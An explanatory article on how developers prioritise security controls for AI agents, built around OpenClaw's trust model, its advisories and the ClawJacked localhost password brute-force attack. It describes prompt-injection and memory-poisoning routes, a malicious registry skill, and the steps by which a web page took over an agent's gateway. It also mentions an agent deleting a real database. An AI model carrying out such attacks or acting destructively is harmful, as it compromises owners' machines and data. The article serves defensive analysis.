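# Prioritising security hardening for AI agents: when a missing control with no known exploit still merits action

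## Missing controls, vulnerabilities and deployment context

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a shell, a browser or email. Security reviews of agents often find missing controls, which are protective measures an agent lacks, whether or not anyone has shown an attack that the gap allows. Every control takes work to build and maintain, and some get in users' way. Developers therefore have to decide whether to add a missing control now, later or never, and this decision is hardest when nobody has produced a working attack.

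Suppose a reviewer examines an agent that sorts email, researches questions on the web and keeps notes between sessions. The reviewer finds three gaps: the agent saves notes to its memory without checking them, has no filter for personal data in what it stores or sends, and doesn't limit how fast it accepts requests. The reviewer knows of no attack that uses any of these gaps. Whether the developer should spend the next week fixing them depends largely on who can get text into the agent and whose data it holds, which the findings don't cover.

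### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and exploits

Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue of types of weakness, and Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue of specific vulnerabilities. MITRE, which maintains the CWE list, defines a weakness in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* as a condition that "under certain circumstances, could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is an instance of one or more weaknesses in a specific product that someone can exploit to compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability. The same CWE weakness can be the root cause of many CVE vulnerabilities, because different products repeat the same mistake.

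A slightly stricter definition than MITRE's is useful for agents. From here on, a vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker cross a boundary the system should enforce. That boundary is usually a trust boundary, which separates the parties or components the system trusts from those it does not. Developers choose where to put it, and a few publish their choice, as the maintainers of the personal agent OpenClaw do. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability to cause harm.

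By these definitions, the unchecked memory in the imaginary agent is a weakness but may not be a vulnerability. It becomes one if someone outside the trust boundary can get text into the memory and that text then changes what the agent does. The lack of a known exploit may mean that no such path exists or that nobody has looked for one, and the finding "memory writes are unchecked" is the same in both cases.

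MITRE also defines a "composite" as a set of two or more weaknesses that must all be present at once for a vulnerability to arise. Removing any one of them eliminates or sharply reduces the risk. Findings about agents can easily fit this definition. For example, unchecked memory may do little harm until the same agent also reads strangers' email and can send messages without asking. The developer can then address whichever part is easiest to change, for instance by requiring approval for outgoing mail, even if the reviewer named a different control.

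Adding any of the three controls to the imaginary agent would count as hardening, which means making attacks harder or less damaging without repairing a specific demonstrated vulnerability. The usual argument for hardening is defence in depth, which means using several controls so that the failure of one does not by itself cause serious harm. The glossary entry for *defense-in-depth* from NIST, the US standards institute, describes barriers "across multiple layers and missions of the organization" and includes people and operations as well as technology.

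Chu (2026) makes the argument more formally in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*. Chu divides an agent into seven layers, including the model, the memory and the tools, and argues that a defence which inspects only one layer's data cannot detect an attack whose payload is entirely in another. For example, a filter on tool results does not check what is already in memory. This follows almost directly from Chu's premise that the layers' data do not overlap. The argument also assumes the worst case, in which a rational attacker finds and exploits the undefended layer. It is a decent reason to want some control at every layer, but it does not help a developer decide which missing control to add first. A developer who applied it strictly would have to treat every gap as urgent.

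### The parts of an agent and the three controls

The model reads text and selects the next action. Tools carry out that action, such as running a command, opening a page or sending a message, and return the results to the model as text. Stored memory keeps information for later sessions. Logs record what the agent did so that someone can reconstruct it afterwards. The control interface is the web page, chat channel or network port through which people give the agent tasks and change its settings.

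This arrangement is hard to secure because instructions and data reach the model in the same form. Chu notes that tool results typically enter the agent's context without any explicit indication of how much to trust them. This allows prompt injection, in which text in an agent's input causes the model to follow an attacker's instructions. If the text ends up in storage, the result is memory poisoning, in which the agent later retrieves false statements or hostile instructions as its own notes.

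Memory validation means checking what an agent stores for later sessions and how far it trusts what it retrieves. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes an open-source example that sits between an agent and its memory store and screens every read and write, partly by looking for signs of prompt injection. Such screening cannot determine whether a statement is true, so it could miss a false one that doesn't look like an attack. For example, in a scenario from *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an attacker keeps repeating a false pricing rule to an AI travel agent until its memory records chartered flights as free.

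PII filtering detects personally identifiable information and removes or masks it before the agent stores, logs or sends it. Developers often want the same treatment for secrets such as passwords and access keys. A filter cannot mask data that the task requires (an agent that books a medical appointment has to send a name), and it does not control who can see the data that remains.

A rate limit is a cap on how often a caller may attempt an action within a set time. It slows password guessing and limits runaway costs, but it does nothing against an attack that needs only one request. OWASP gives the example of an office assistant that follows instructions hidden in outside content, searches the user's private data and sends what it finds to the attacker in a single calendar invitation.

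The controls also interact, so the order in which a developer adds them can matter as much as the number. OWASP recommends comprehensive, signed and immutable logs for accountability, but in an agent without a PII filter, these logs would preserve personal data that nobody could later delete.

A lack of known incidents is less reassuring for memory than for the other two gaps, because operators may have no way of seeing an attack. A flood of requests shows up on a bill or in a traffic graph. With poisoned memory, as Chu points out, the planting looks like a normal write and the later misuse looks like a normal read, possibly weeks apart, and no single session contains evidence of both.

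### Three kinds of deployment

The same code can run in different settings. In a single-user local deployment, one person runs the agent on a machine they control and doesn't intend anyone else to have access. In a multi-tenant deployment, customers share one service but must not see or affect each other's data. An agent is publicly exposed when strangers on the internet can reach it or its control interface.

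| Deployment | Who can send input | Whose data is at stake | Who pays for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-user local | The owner, and the authors of any page, email or file that the agent reads | The owner's, and that of people who write to the owner | The owner |
| Multi-tenant | Every customer, and the authors of content that customers bring in | All customers' | The provider for computing; customers for leaked data and lost service |
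| Public exposure | Anyone who finds the address, and the authors of content that the agent reads | Everything the agent can reach | Whoever runs the agent |

The rows overlap. An agent can become publicly exposed, sometimes through one changed setting, and a service with many customers normally has a login page that strangers can reach too.

The three findings change weight from row to row, though not all for the same reason. A missing rate limit matters less on a private machine, where only the owner should be sending requests through the control interface. The owner has little reason to flood their own agent, though a badly written loop could still run up a bill. On a shared service, OWASP describes an attacker who sends requests that trigger large numbers of calls to an outside service, which uses up the quota, blocks legitimate users and leaves the operator with the costs. The weight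 of the memory finding depends on who reads the poisoned entry. In OWASP's customer-service scenario, an attacker corrupts a shared store with false refund policies, which other agents then apply to other people's disputes. In a private notebook, the same false entry misleads one person's agent, which may still be serious if the agent can spend the person's money.

A missing PII filter is harder to assess because its importance depends on where the agent's language model runs. The owner of a local agent already has the data on the machine, so masking it there gives them little protection. But if the agent calls a model on someone else's servers, the data leaves the machine with every request. OWASP's description of an agent's architecture allows for both local and remote models, so a reviewer would first have to find out which one this agent uses.

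### Why a local agent still reads hostile text

Developers sometimes dismiss findings about an agent because it "only runs locally". They often mean that its control interface listens on localhost, also called loopback, the network address that programs on the same computer use to reach each other. Other computers cannot connect to that address directly, so this is a real protection.

But a local agent still reads text from outside, including web pages, email and files, and the people who wrote that text need no connection to the machine. Chu ranks the sources of instructions in a typical agent by how much trust they deserve, with the developer first, then the operator, the user and finally the environment, which includes web pages and tool results. Chu observes that most agents implicitly give the environment high trust.

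OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that Cisco researchers found and named MemoryTrap. A developer clones a repository, copying someone else's project onto their own computer. The agent notices that some software packages are missing and suggests installing them, and the developer approves. The malicious payload then reaches the agent's persistent memory and its global hooks, which are scripts that run automatically as the agent works. From there it affects later sessions in unrelated projects, even after a reboot. Nobody connects to the developer's machine from outside, and the approval step gives little protection because developers routinely approve installing missing packages.

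A private network address makes a missing limit on callers much less serious, but it does very little to reduce the risk from unchecked memory. The hypothetical agent reads email and the web, so that risk remains wherever it runs.

### How checklists produce findings

Many reviewers work from published lists, and the best known for agents is the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies with input, and a review board with members from bodies such as NIST and the European Commission evaluated the result. The table gives the ten entries, condensed from Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, alongside the incidents linked to them in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a launch article by three of the project's leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario.

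| Entry | Risk | Incident named at launch |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Goal hijack: injected text redirects the agent's plans | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 | Misuse of legitimate tools | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 | Abuse of identity and inherited privileges | None |
| ASI04 | Compromised third-party components | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | AutoGPT remote code execution |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | Gemini memory attack |
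| ASI07 | Insecure communication between agents | None |
| ASI08 | Failures that cascade across agents and systems | None |
| ASI09 | Exploitation of users' trust in the agent | None |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | Replit |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that "these are not theoretical risks" and name a case for six of the ten risks, though the cases vary in strength. In the Amazon Q incident, an attacker got a destructive instruction into a published update of a coding assistant, but according to OWASP's threat guide it failed to execute as intended. The Replit agent deleted a real database with no attacker involved. An incident in one product shows that a type of failure can happen, which in CWE terms is evidence about the weakness. The reviewer still has to establish whether the agent under review has the vulnerability.

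The list names risks. OWASP's guide, which the project updated to match the Top 10, shows how a reviewer can get from a risk to a missing control. It has six yes-or-no questions, including whether the agent relies on stored memory for decision-making. If the answer is yes, the guide directs the reviewer to memory poisoning and a set of mitigations written as commands, beginning with "Implement memory content validation". The entry for resource overload likewise calls for quotas and rate limits. The reviewer then checks the code for each measure and records any that are missing as absent controls.

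The third finding has a similar origin. OWASP keeps a separate Top 10 for applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) published the latest edition in August, basing it on research into thousands of incidents. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that sensitive information disclosure is second and unbounded consumption sixth. These positions describe applications in general, so they don't show whether a filter should come before a rate limit in one person's email agent.

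None of the guide's six questions covers who can reach the agent or whether customers share it. The guide lists eight preventive measures for memory alone, including cryptographic validation of long-term data and outside validation before a memory persists across sessions. A one-person project will probably lack most of them, and a diligent reviewer could report each as a separate gap. OWASP advises readers to choose a threat-modelling method that suits their organisation, and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* also recommends threat modelling before deployment. A reviewer who uses the checklist without threat modelling loses the deployment context. Scoring methods can restore some of that context if someone supplies it.

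Records of real decisions are a useful check on the points above. The following sections cover cases where something is known about the outcome: a maintainer accepted or refused a change, researchers measured an attack, or intruders took data. These cases probably overstate how often a missing control leads to harm, because a control that was missing for years without incident seldom leaves a public record.

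## How OpenClaw decides which reports are vulnerabilities

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own machines. Its owner sends it requests through a chat platform such as Telegram, Slack or WhatsApp, and it can run shell commands, edit files and use a web browser to carry them out. It first appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot and was renamed OpenClaw in January 2026. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) reports that it gained more than 100,000 GitHub stars within weeks. Its popularity made it a target for security researchers before it had a mature process for handling their reports. The maintainers have since written down what they do and don't count as a vulnerability.

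### One trust boundary per gateway

The gateway is the central program in an OpenClaw installation. It checks who is connecting, passes messages from the chat platforms to the agent, and passes the agent's commands to the machine that carries them out. Under OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, each gateway serves one trust boundary, meaning either a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. Anyone who logs in to the gateway or can edit its settings on disk counts as a trusted operator. People who don't trust each other need separate gateways, ideally on separate machines. A company hosting OpenClaw for many customers should run an isolated gateway for each one.

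Every OpenClaw conversation has a session key, a label that the gateway uses to find the right history. If a bank's customer could read someone else's messages by typing in that person's label, the bank would have a serious vulnerability, but OpenClaw uses the key only to route messages, not to grant permissions. By default, any agent with tools that runs outside a sandbox (a restricted environment for running commands) can read the conversations of every other agent on the same gateway, including those with other users. The maintainers consider this normal because everyone on a gateway already shares the same authority.

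The maintainers do not extend this trust to the language model, which OpenClaw's *Security Policy* describes as "not a trusted principal". The policy tells readers to assume that injected text can manipulate the model, so protection has to come from logins, restrictions on tools, sandboxing and approval prompts. Owners should therefore decide who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and only then consider how well the model resists manipulation.

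### Findings the maintainers close without action

The trust model lists common findings that the maintainers close without changing anything. One is prompt injection that doesn't bypass a login, a tool restriction or a sandbox. The maintainers don't count it as a vulnerability if a web page causes the agent to send an embarrassing message that it already had permission to send, but they do if the page causes a sandboxed agent to run a command outside its sandbox.

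The default settings broaden this exclusion. OpenClaw lets the agent run commands on the owner's machine without asking for approval, which the maintainers describe as an intentional choice for a single trusted operator. A hostile web page could therefore get the agent to run a damaging command without crossing any boundary that OpenClaw recognises. Switching on the sandbox gives the owner some protection, and the maintainers would treat a failure of the sandbox boundary as a vulnerability.

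The maintainers also close reports that assume hostile users share one gateway. Typically, the reporter shows that one operator can list or read another's sessions and calls this a missing permission check. The observation is correct, but the two operators should have had separate gateways.

A third entry is missing web headers on a gateway that only listens on localhost. The usual example is HSTS, a header that tells browsers to use only encrypted connections to a site. It protects people whose traffic crosses a network that someone else might control. Traffic to a localhost gateway stays on the machine, so the header would add very little protection. Automated scanners still report the missing header because they don't check where the service runs.

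In each case the reviewer may be right that a control is missing. The maintainers ask whether its absence lets someone cross a boundary they promised to enforce, which is close to the stricter definition of a vulnerability in the previous section. To get the fastest handling, a report needs a working reproduction on the latest version and a demonstrated impact tied to a documented boundary, so a report of a missing control with no known exploit cannot qualify.

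A report that the maintainers don't class as a vulnerability can still lead to a change, because OpenClaw has a separate category for hardening. For example, one route for running commands may detect deliberately disguised commands while another doesn't. Unless someone shows that the difference makes it possible to bypass a boundary, the maintainers call it a hardening finding, and may close it or track it at low priority.

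### The rule on memory files

OpenClaw keeps its long-term memory in ordinary text files, such as MEMORY.md. Under its June 2026 policy, reports that require write access to these files were out of scope. The maintainers reason that anyone who can edit the files has already crossed the operator boundary. For example, they would reject a report in which an attacker writes malicious content into a memory file and the agent's memory search later returns it.

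The memory rule is fairly recent and was not in the February policy for OpenClaw release 2026.2.21. A later version of OpenClaw's *Security Policy* added it and also excluded all prompt injection attacks. By June the maintainers had narrowed the prompt injection exclusion to attacks that bypass no boundary, but they had kept the memory rule. The September version of the trust model does not mention memory files by name, though it still treats anyone who can modify the gateway's stored state as a trusted operator.

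A report can still count as a vulnerability when the attacker needs write access to the machine. OSV's *GHSA-5gj7-jf77-q2q2*, an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in OpenClaw's list of safe commands. The list trusted whole directories, so an attacker who could place a program with the right name in one of them could get OpenClaw to run it. The maintainers accepted this as a medium-severity vulnerability in February 2026. The difference seems to be that they promise to enforce the command list but make no promise about the contents of memory.

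### How the built-in audit changes severity

OpenClaw has a command that audits an installation and grades each finding as "info", "warn" or "critical". The grade often depends on the deployment. According to OpenClaw's *Running the security audit*, the audit reports agents' access to each other's sessions as "info" if one person runs several agents with the default settings. It raises this to "warn" when it finds signs of mixed trust, such as tool restrictions on only some of the agents or a chat channel that several people can use. If every agent runs in a sandbox with the default limits, the audit doesn't report this access.

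The table lists this check and five others from OpenClaw's *Security audit checks*. Tailscale, in the second row, connects a person's devices in a private network and can also publish a service to the internet.

| What the audit finds | Severity |
|---|---|
| Several agents can read each other's sessions | Info, or warn if there are signs of mixed trust |
| Tailscale makes the gateway reachable from other machines | Info on the private network, critical on the public internet |
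| Shared or public chat rooms can reach an agent that runs commands | Warn, or critical if any such agent has full command permissions |
| The settings look like those of a multi-user installation | Warn |
| An exposed login has no rate limit | Warn |
| The gateway accepts remote connections without a password or token | Critical |

The warning about rate limits concerns an exposed login. A missing limit ranks below a missing password, which makes sense because limiting password guesses doesn't help when no password is required. The next section covers a password attack through localhost, where OpenClaw did not apply its login limit.

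The maintainers also publish an order for dealing with findings. They advise owners to start by locking down any agent that has tools and accepts messages from anyone. Public network exposure comes next, and they say to fix it immediately. The choice of model comes last. This order gives more weight to who can reach the agent than to how many controls it lacks, and a developer could apply it to the three findings from the previous section without waiting for an exploit.

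In its ordinary mode, OpenClaw's audit reads settings and file permissions but does not monitor the agent as it runs. It can detect that several people share a channel, but not whether they trust each other. None of the listed checks examines what is in memory. The closest ones check who else on the machine can read or change the files, which would not detect a false note that the agent wrote itself. Similarly, the audit warns when other users can read logs that may contain passwords, and it suggests restricting access to the file.

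### The case for a stated boundary

A published boundary lets different maintainers judge similar reports the same way. Two advisories show them applying it to borderline cases. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) concerns a guard that should have stopped the model from changing the gateway's saved settings. The maintainers kept the severity at high, even though only the owner could reach the vulnerable entry point, because the guard was the explicit boundary between the untrusted model and the operator. In GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026), the model could supply an address on the local machine and cause OpenClaw to send the gateway's credentials there. The maintainers treated this as a vulnerability too, while restating that operators and installed plugins remain trusted.

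The policy also saves work. OpenClaw has no bug bounty and no budget for paid reports, and the maintainers say their requirements are strict because AI scanners generate so many findings. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) provides some independent evidence of noise. It classified only 180 of the 358 security-labelled issues it collected from OpenClaw's public repository as describing a concrete security concern. These were public issues, not private vulnerability reports, so the count doesn't measure how much time the policy saves.

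OpenClaw also received many genuine reports. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 security advisories against it between 31 January and 15 April 2026, about six a day, in three waves of 73, 150 and 247. They sorted the advisories by system component and attack technique, and compared the code before and after selected fixes. Just over half involved the gateway's connection interface (121) or the chat channels (119). Another 77 involved the component that checks commands before they run.

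In many of these, OpenClaw plainly failed to enforce a boundary it had promised. In one, an owner could allow messages from a particular user of Nextcloud Talk, a chat platform. OpenClaw accepted a sender if either their permanent identifier or their display name matched the allowed name, but users could change their display names. A stranger could therefore rename themselves "alice" and gain alice's access. The maintainers fixed this by no longer checking display names. Suwansathit and colleagues found 13 advisories with the same root cause across different chat platforms.

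Other flaws had moderate or high ratings individually, but together they gave an attacker full control. An agent's tool call could name any address as the gateway, and OpenClaw would then send its login token there. An attacker with the token could rewrite the list of approved commands, and the next command would run on the owner's machine. Such combinations are a problem for any policy that judges reports one at a time, because a finding closed as mere hardening could later turn out to be part of one.

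The study's detailed chapters still use the counts from February, when the set contained 190 advisories, so its analysis of root causes covers far fewer advisories than the headline total. The study gives no figure for reports that the maintainers rejected, and it counts flaws, which is weak evidence of how often anyone attacked them. The researchers classified only 11 advisories, or 2.3%, under the agent's context window, the text that the model reads. That count is low partly because OpenClaw's policy excludes most prompt injection from the definition of a vulnerability, so it doesn't show that hostile text is a minor risk.

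### Hostile text that reaches memory through the agent

The memory rule assumes that an attacker needs access to the agent's memory files. But the agent can write to those files itself, so an attacker could poison its memory through a web page that the agent reads and takes notes on. An optional setting confines the agent's file tools to its workspace, but the memory files are stored there, so the setting does not prevent this attack.

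Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* describes a more elaborate version, in which the agent stores several fragments that look harmless but later combine into instructions. Palo Alto Networks sells security products and has an interest in making the threat sound serious, but the basic route requires no unusual techniques. OpenClaw's maintainers acknowledge the first half of that route in a July 2026 version of *Security*, where they warn that even if only the owner can message the agent, any untrusted content it reads can carry hostile instructions.

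The policy treats the model as untrusted but trusts files that the model can write. A report of the route above would probably be excluded on two grounds, because the injection bypasses no boundary and the poisoned text is in a file that OpenClaw trusts. The report would qualify only if the agent then bypassed an approval prompt, a sandbox or another recognised control, and few of these controls apply under the default settings.

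The maintainers' position is still understandable. Nobody knows how to make a language model reliably ignore hostile text, so if the maintainers accepted every successful injection as a vulnerability, they would face endless reports that no patch could resolve. Limiting what a manipulated agent can do is more achievable. But an owner who reads the list quickly can easily mistake "not a vulnerability" for "not a risk".

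In practice the maintainers have accepted more reports than their rules require. Suwansathit and colleagues describe an advisory about messages that one agent session sends to another. OpenClaw stored these messages as though the user had typed them, so an attacker who influenced one session could give instructions to another. The maintainers added a label recording each message's source and stopped the memory feature from saving these messages as part of the user's history. This is a form of memory validation because it uses a message's source to control whether it enters memory. Four other advisories dealt with outside text, such as Slack channel descriptions, that reached the model's context and could pass for instructions. These cases show that at least some paths into the model's context are narrow enough to fix in code.

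OpenClaw's trust in add-ons raises a similar difficulty. The policy excludes reports that only show a malicious plugin doing harm after the operator has installed it. Suwansathit and colleagues document a malicious "skill", a package of instructions for the agent, on OpenClaw's public registry. It was presented as a source of financial data, but its instructions directed users to install a program that would download an attacker's code. Installing it was the operator's decision, so OpenClaw's runtime boundaries had not failed, but an owner who followed the instructions would still have been compromised.

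### Deployments outside the assumptions

The policy also depends on people using OpenClaw as the maintainers intend. Public internet exposure and uses that the documentation advises against are out of scope. The defaults help limit exposure. According to the current overview in OpenClaw's *Security*, a normal installation listens only on localhost, and most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of passing the message to the agent. Container images, however, listen on an exposed address by default, and the maintainers tell owners to add a login.

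Some users depart from the recommended setup, and a later section covers how many installations are exposed. Akhond and colleagues studied what these users report. They collected more than 25,000 posts from 13 OpenClaw-related Reddit communities from January to July 2026. Two language models filtered the posts, and the researchers manually reviewed the 1,218 that both flagged. They kept 162 of these posts, along with the 180 GitHub issues. Two people independently coded each item using MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses, and a third settled disagreements. The coders agreed exactly on about 97% of items.

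Of the 521 weaknesses Akhond and colleagues identified, 35% were problems with access, such as exposed gateways, weak logins and overly broad permissions. Exposure of sensitive data accounted for 18% and injection for 17%. The injection share is far higher than the 2.3% of advisories in the context window category. The two categories are not equivalent, because the injection figure includes ordinary failures to check input, but the gap is what one would expect if OpenClaw's policy keeps many complaints about hostile text out of the advisories. Uncontrolled use of resources accounted for only 3.5%. In one such case, an agent got stuck in a retry loop overnight and used about two million tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, in six hours. No attacker was involved, and a limit on incoming requests would not have helped, because the agent was repeating its own work.

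These figures describe public complaints. Akhond and colleagues did not confirm that the weaknesses were exploitable, and they warn that private disclosures, company deployments and silent failures may be missing. The filter could also have missed relevant posts. The researchers found none among 200 posts that both models had rejected, but if even 1% of the roughly 24,000 discarded posts were relevant, the filter missed about 240, more than the study kept.

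### Which controls practitioners recommend

Akhond and colleagues also extracted 543 suggested mitigations from 315 comments on the Reddit posts. The largest group, at 27%, concerned access control and least privilege, which means giving the agent only the permissions its task needs. One commenter suggested giving the agent its own GitHub token that could only propose changes to code. Isolation, for instance in a container or virtual machine, made up 17%, followed by monitoring at 14% and checks on third-party skills and plugins at 12%. Credential management, human approval and reduced network exposure each made up about 10%.

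This broadly matches the maintainers' advice to settle who can reach the agent and what it can do before worrying about the model. It also suggests that many users want protection against attacks that OpenClaw would not classify as vulnerabilities. An agent in a container with a narrow token can do less damage after a prompt injection, whether or not the injection crossed a recognised boundary. However, the percentages measure how often people made a suggestion, and nobody tested whether the suggestions worked.

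Memory validation, PII filtering and rate limits are not among the seven headings, although credential management partly covers secrets. Their absence is weak evidence that they matter less, because the commenters were mostly advising other owners. An owner can create a restricted token or start a container in an afternoon, but would have to change OpenClaw's code to check what enters its memory. Akhond and colleagues argue that users are compensating for weak or missing safeguards, and that developers should build these controls into the agent and switch them on by default.

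## The login rate limit that OpenClaw did not apply to localhost

In February 2026, OpenClaw's maintainers added an optional limit on failed logins, but it did not apply to connections from localhost. Within two weeks, researchers at Oasis Security, which sells access management for AI agents, showed that a web page open in the owner's browser could guess the gateway's password and take over the agent. The flaw is CVE-2026-32025, which TechRadar's *A human-chosen password doesn't stand a chance* and other accounts call ClawJacked.

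### Why the maintainers exempted localhost

The limit came from pull request 15035, a proposed change to OpenClaw's code. *feat(gateway): add auth rate-limiting & brute-force protection* (Buerbaumer and Steinberger, 2026) describes a limiter that counts failed logins from each network address and, by default, locks an address out for five minutes after ten failures within a minute. The commit record shown with OpenClaw's *OpenResponses API* (2026) dates the change to 13 February 2026.

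The limiter was opt-in, so the gateway created it only if the owner had configured it. Even then it ignored loopback addresses, "so local CLI sessions are never locked out". (A CLI, or command-line interface, is a tool that people use by typing commands in a terminal.)

The concern about lockouts was reasonable, because a lockout applies to a whole address and every program on the computer reaches the gateway from the same one. A forgotten script that kept retrying an old password could lock the owner out of their own agent for five minutes at a time. Exempting localhost avoids this, and does no harm if only the owner's programs can connect from that address.

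Owners could turn the exemption off, but the documentation suggested doing so only for "test setups or strict proxy deployments". Buerbaumer and Steinberger also included an automated test confirming that a failed login from localhost does not cause a lockout. The exemption therefore worked as designed, and a reviewer looking for coding mistakes would have found none.

### How a web page reaches localhost

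The gateway can use a loopback address to identify which machine a connection came from, but not who wrote the code that opened it. Browsers routinely run code written by strangers, and when a script on a web page connects to localhost, the connection has the same source address as one from the owner's terminal.

Browsers restrict what a page can do with ordinary web requests to other sites, but those rules don't block WebSockets, the two-way connections that OpenClaw's gateway uses. The browser does attach an Origin header naming the site the page came from, which the server can use to refuse connections from unfamiliar sites. OpenClaw checked this header only for clients that identified themselves as its own dashboard or web chat, so a hostile page could avoid the check by reporting a different client type.

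The maintainers had already dealt with attacks by this route. Admin By Request, a security vendor, describes a flaw in which a hostile page could open a WebSocket to the gateway, steal the login token and take full control. OpenClaw patched it on 29 January, 15 days before the login limit. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-26317* covers a flaw in the local service that OpenClaw uses to control a browser. A malicious site could exploit this flaw to open tabs or change cookies until version 2026.2.14 blocked such requests.

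Before Oasis reported the password attack, the maintainers had already put in writing that local connections need authentication. In GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-pfv7-rr5m-qmv6*, which they triaged when 2026.2.17 was the newest version, they required a token for a browser-extension service that had accepted local connections without one. They kept the loopback checks as defence in depth, "not as authentication". The login limiter still exempted loopback addresses.

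Other local AI software has this problem too. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a Windows configuration of NVIDIA's NemoClaw that exposes a local model server with no login. An attacker could reach it by DNS rebinding, in which a website's name first leads to the attacker's server and then to an address on the victim's side, so the browser treats both as the same site. The attacker could then plant lasting instructions in the model. A limit on failed logins would not have helped, because there was no password to guess.

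### What Oasis Security demonstrated

Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) describes an attack on a developer whose gateway listens only on localhost and requires a password. The developer visits a hostile page, and its script connects to the gateway and starts guessing the password. In Oasis's lab tests, browser JavaScript alone sustained hundreds of guesses a second. The gateway did not count, throttle or log the failed guesses.

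A correct password should not have been enough to use the gateway, because the owner normally has to approve each new device first. But OpenClaw automatically approved devices connecting from localhost without showing a prompt, which removed the one step at which the owner might have noticed the attack.

The attacker's script then had administrator access. It could read the gateway's settings and logs, list the paired devices and send the agent instructions, for example to search the developer's Slack history for access keys or run commands on a paired device. Oasis Security ran the whole attack from an unrelated website, and the user saw no sign of it.

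Oasis accurately describes the attack as working on OpenClaw "running exactly as documented", but this makes it sound more general than it was. The official advisory, GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's browser-origin WebSocket auth hardening gap could enable loopback password brute-force chains* (2026), lists four conditions. The gateway must be reachable on localhost, which is the default. The owner must use a password, the attacker must be able to guess it in a feasible number of attempts, and the owner must visit a page the attacker controls. OpenClaw's setup wizard generated a token by default, so many owners probably didn't use a password. Oasis doesn't say how many did.

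Oasis also mostly blames the exemption, but owners who had never configured the limiter had no limit at all. The advisory lists all earlier versions as affected, including those from before 13 February. The pull request therefore did not create the vulnerability, and deleting the exemption would have protected only the owners who had turned the limiter on.

### How much protection the limit gives

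If we take Oasis's "hundreds" of guesses a second as 300, trying a list of 10,000 common passwords takes about 33 seconds, well within an ordinary visit to a web page. With the limit on, the attacker must wait five minutes after every ten guesses. The same list then needs 999 waits, which take about three and a half days.

A careful attacker can finish sooner by staying under the limit. The limiter locks an address out at the tenth failure within a minute, so a script that makes nine guesses a minute never triggers it and gets through the list in 1,111 minutes, or about 18.5 hours. OpenClaw's code is public, so an attacker can look up the limit, and it is safer to plan with this lower figure. The owner would still have to leave the hostile page open for most of a day.

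The table gives the time needed to try every possible password. On average an attacker would need about half as long, or less if they tried the most popular passwords first.

| What the attacker has to search | No limit, 300 guesses a second | Ten guesses, then a five-minute lockout | Nine guesses a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 common passwords | 33 seconds | 3.5 days | 18.5 hours |
| 1,000,000 likely passwords | 56 minutes | 347 days | 77 days |
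| Eight random lowercase letters | 22 years | About 200,000 years | About 44,000 years |
| A token of 32 random hexadecimal digits | About 10²⁸ years | Over 10³² years | Over 10³¹ years |

The limit makes a practical difference only in the first two rows. A long random token is safe with or without it, and guessing even eight random letters would take longer than any visit to a web page. The limit also does almost nothing for an owner whose password is "123456", because the attacker will try that within the first nine guesses.

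How much a rate limit helps therefore depends heavily on the credential it protects. A developer could add the missing limit or replace user-chosen passwords with generated tokens, and tokens are the stronger protection against this attack. However, OpenClaw could not easily have dropped passwords altogether, because its built-in way of publishing a gateway to the internet through Tailscale requires one.

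### The fix and the exemption it left in place

The maintainers rated the flaw high severity and, according to Oasis Security, pushed a fix less than 24 hours after the report. OpenClaw dates the corrected version, 2026.2.25, to the early morning of 26 February, the day Oasis published its findings.

OpenClaw's *fix(gateway): harden browser websocket auth chain* changed all three behaviours that the attack combined. The gateway began checking the Origin header of every direct WebSocket connection from a browser, whatever type of client it reported. It stopped silently approving new devices for browser clients other than OpenClaw's own dashboard and web chat. It also gained a second login limiter that applies to browser connections, including those from localhost, and needs no configuration.

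This is close to what MITRE calls a composite, where several weaknesses have to be present together. The Origin check alone should have stopped the hostile page before its first guess. The limiter alone would have slowed the guessing by a factor of about 2,000, and a pairing prompt alone would have alerted the owner. The maintainers could have closed the report after one change, but they made all three, which reduced the chance that a later mistake in one check would reopen the same attack.

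OpenClaw kept the localhost exemption for command-line tools, and the reason for it had become stronger. If browser pages and terminal tools had shared one count, a hostile page could have locked out the owner's terminal by guessing wrong ten times. The owner's successful logins could also have reset the attacker's count. Treating browser connections separately avoids both problems.

The Origin header is a decent test for which connections should get a narrower exemption, because the browser sets it and a page's script cannot remove it. A malicious program already running on the computer could leave the header out, but such a program can often read the gateway's credentials from disk, so it has little need to guess them.

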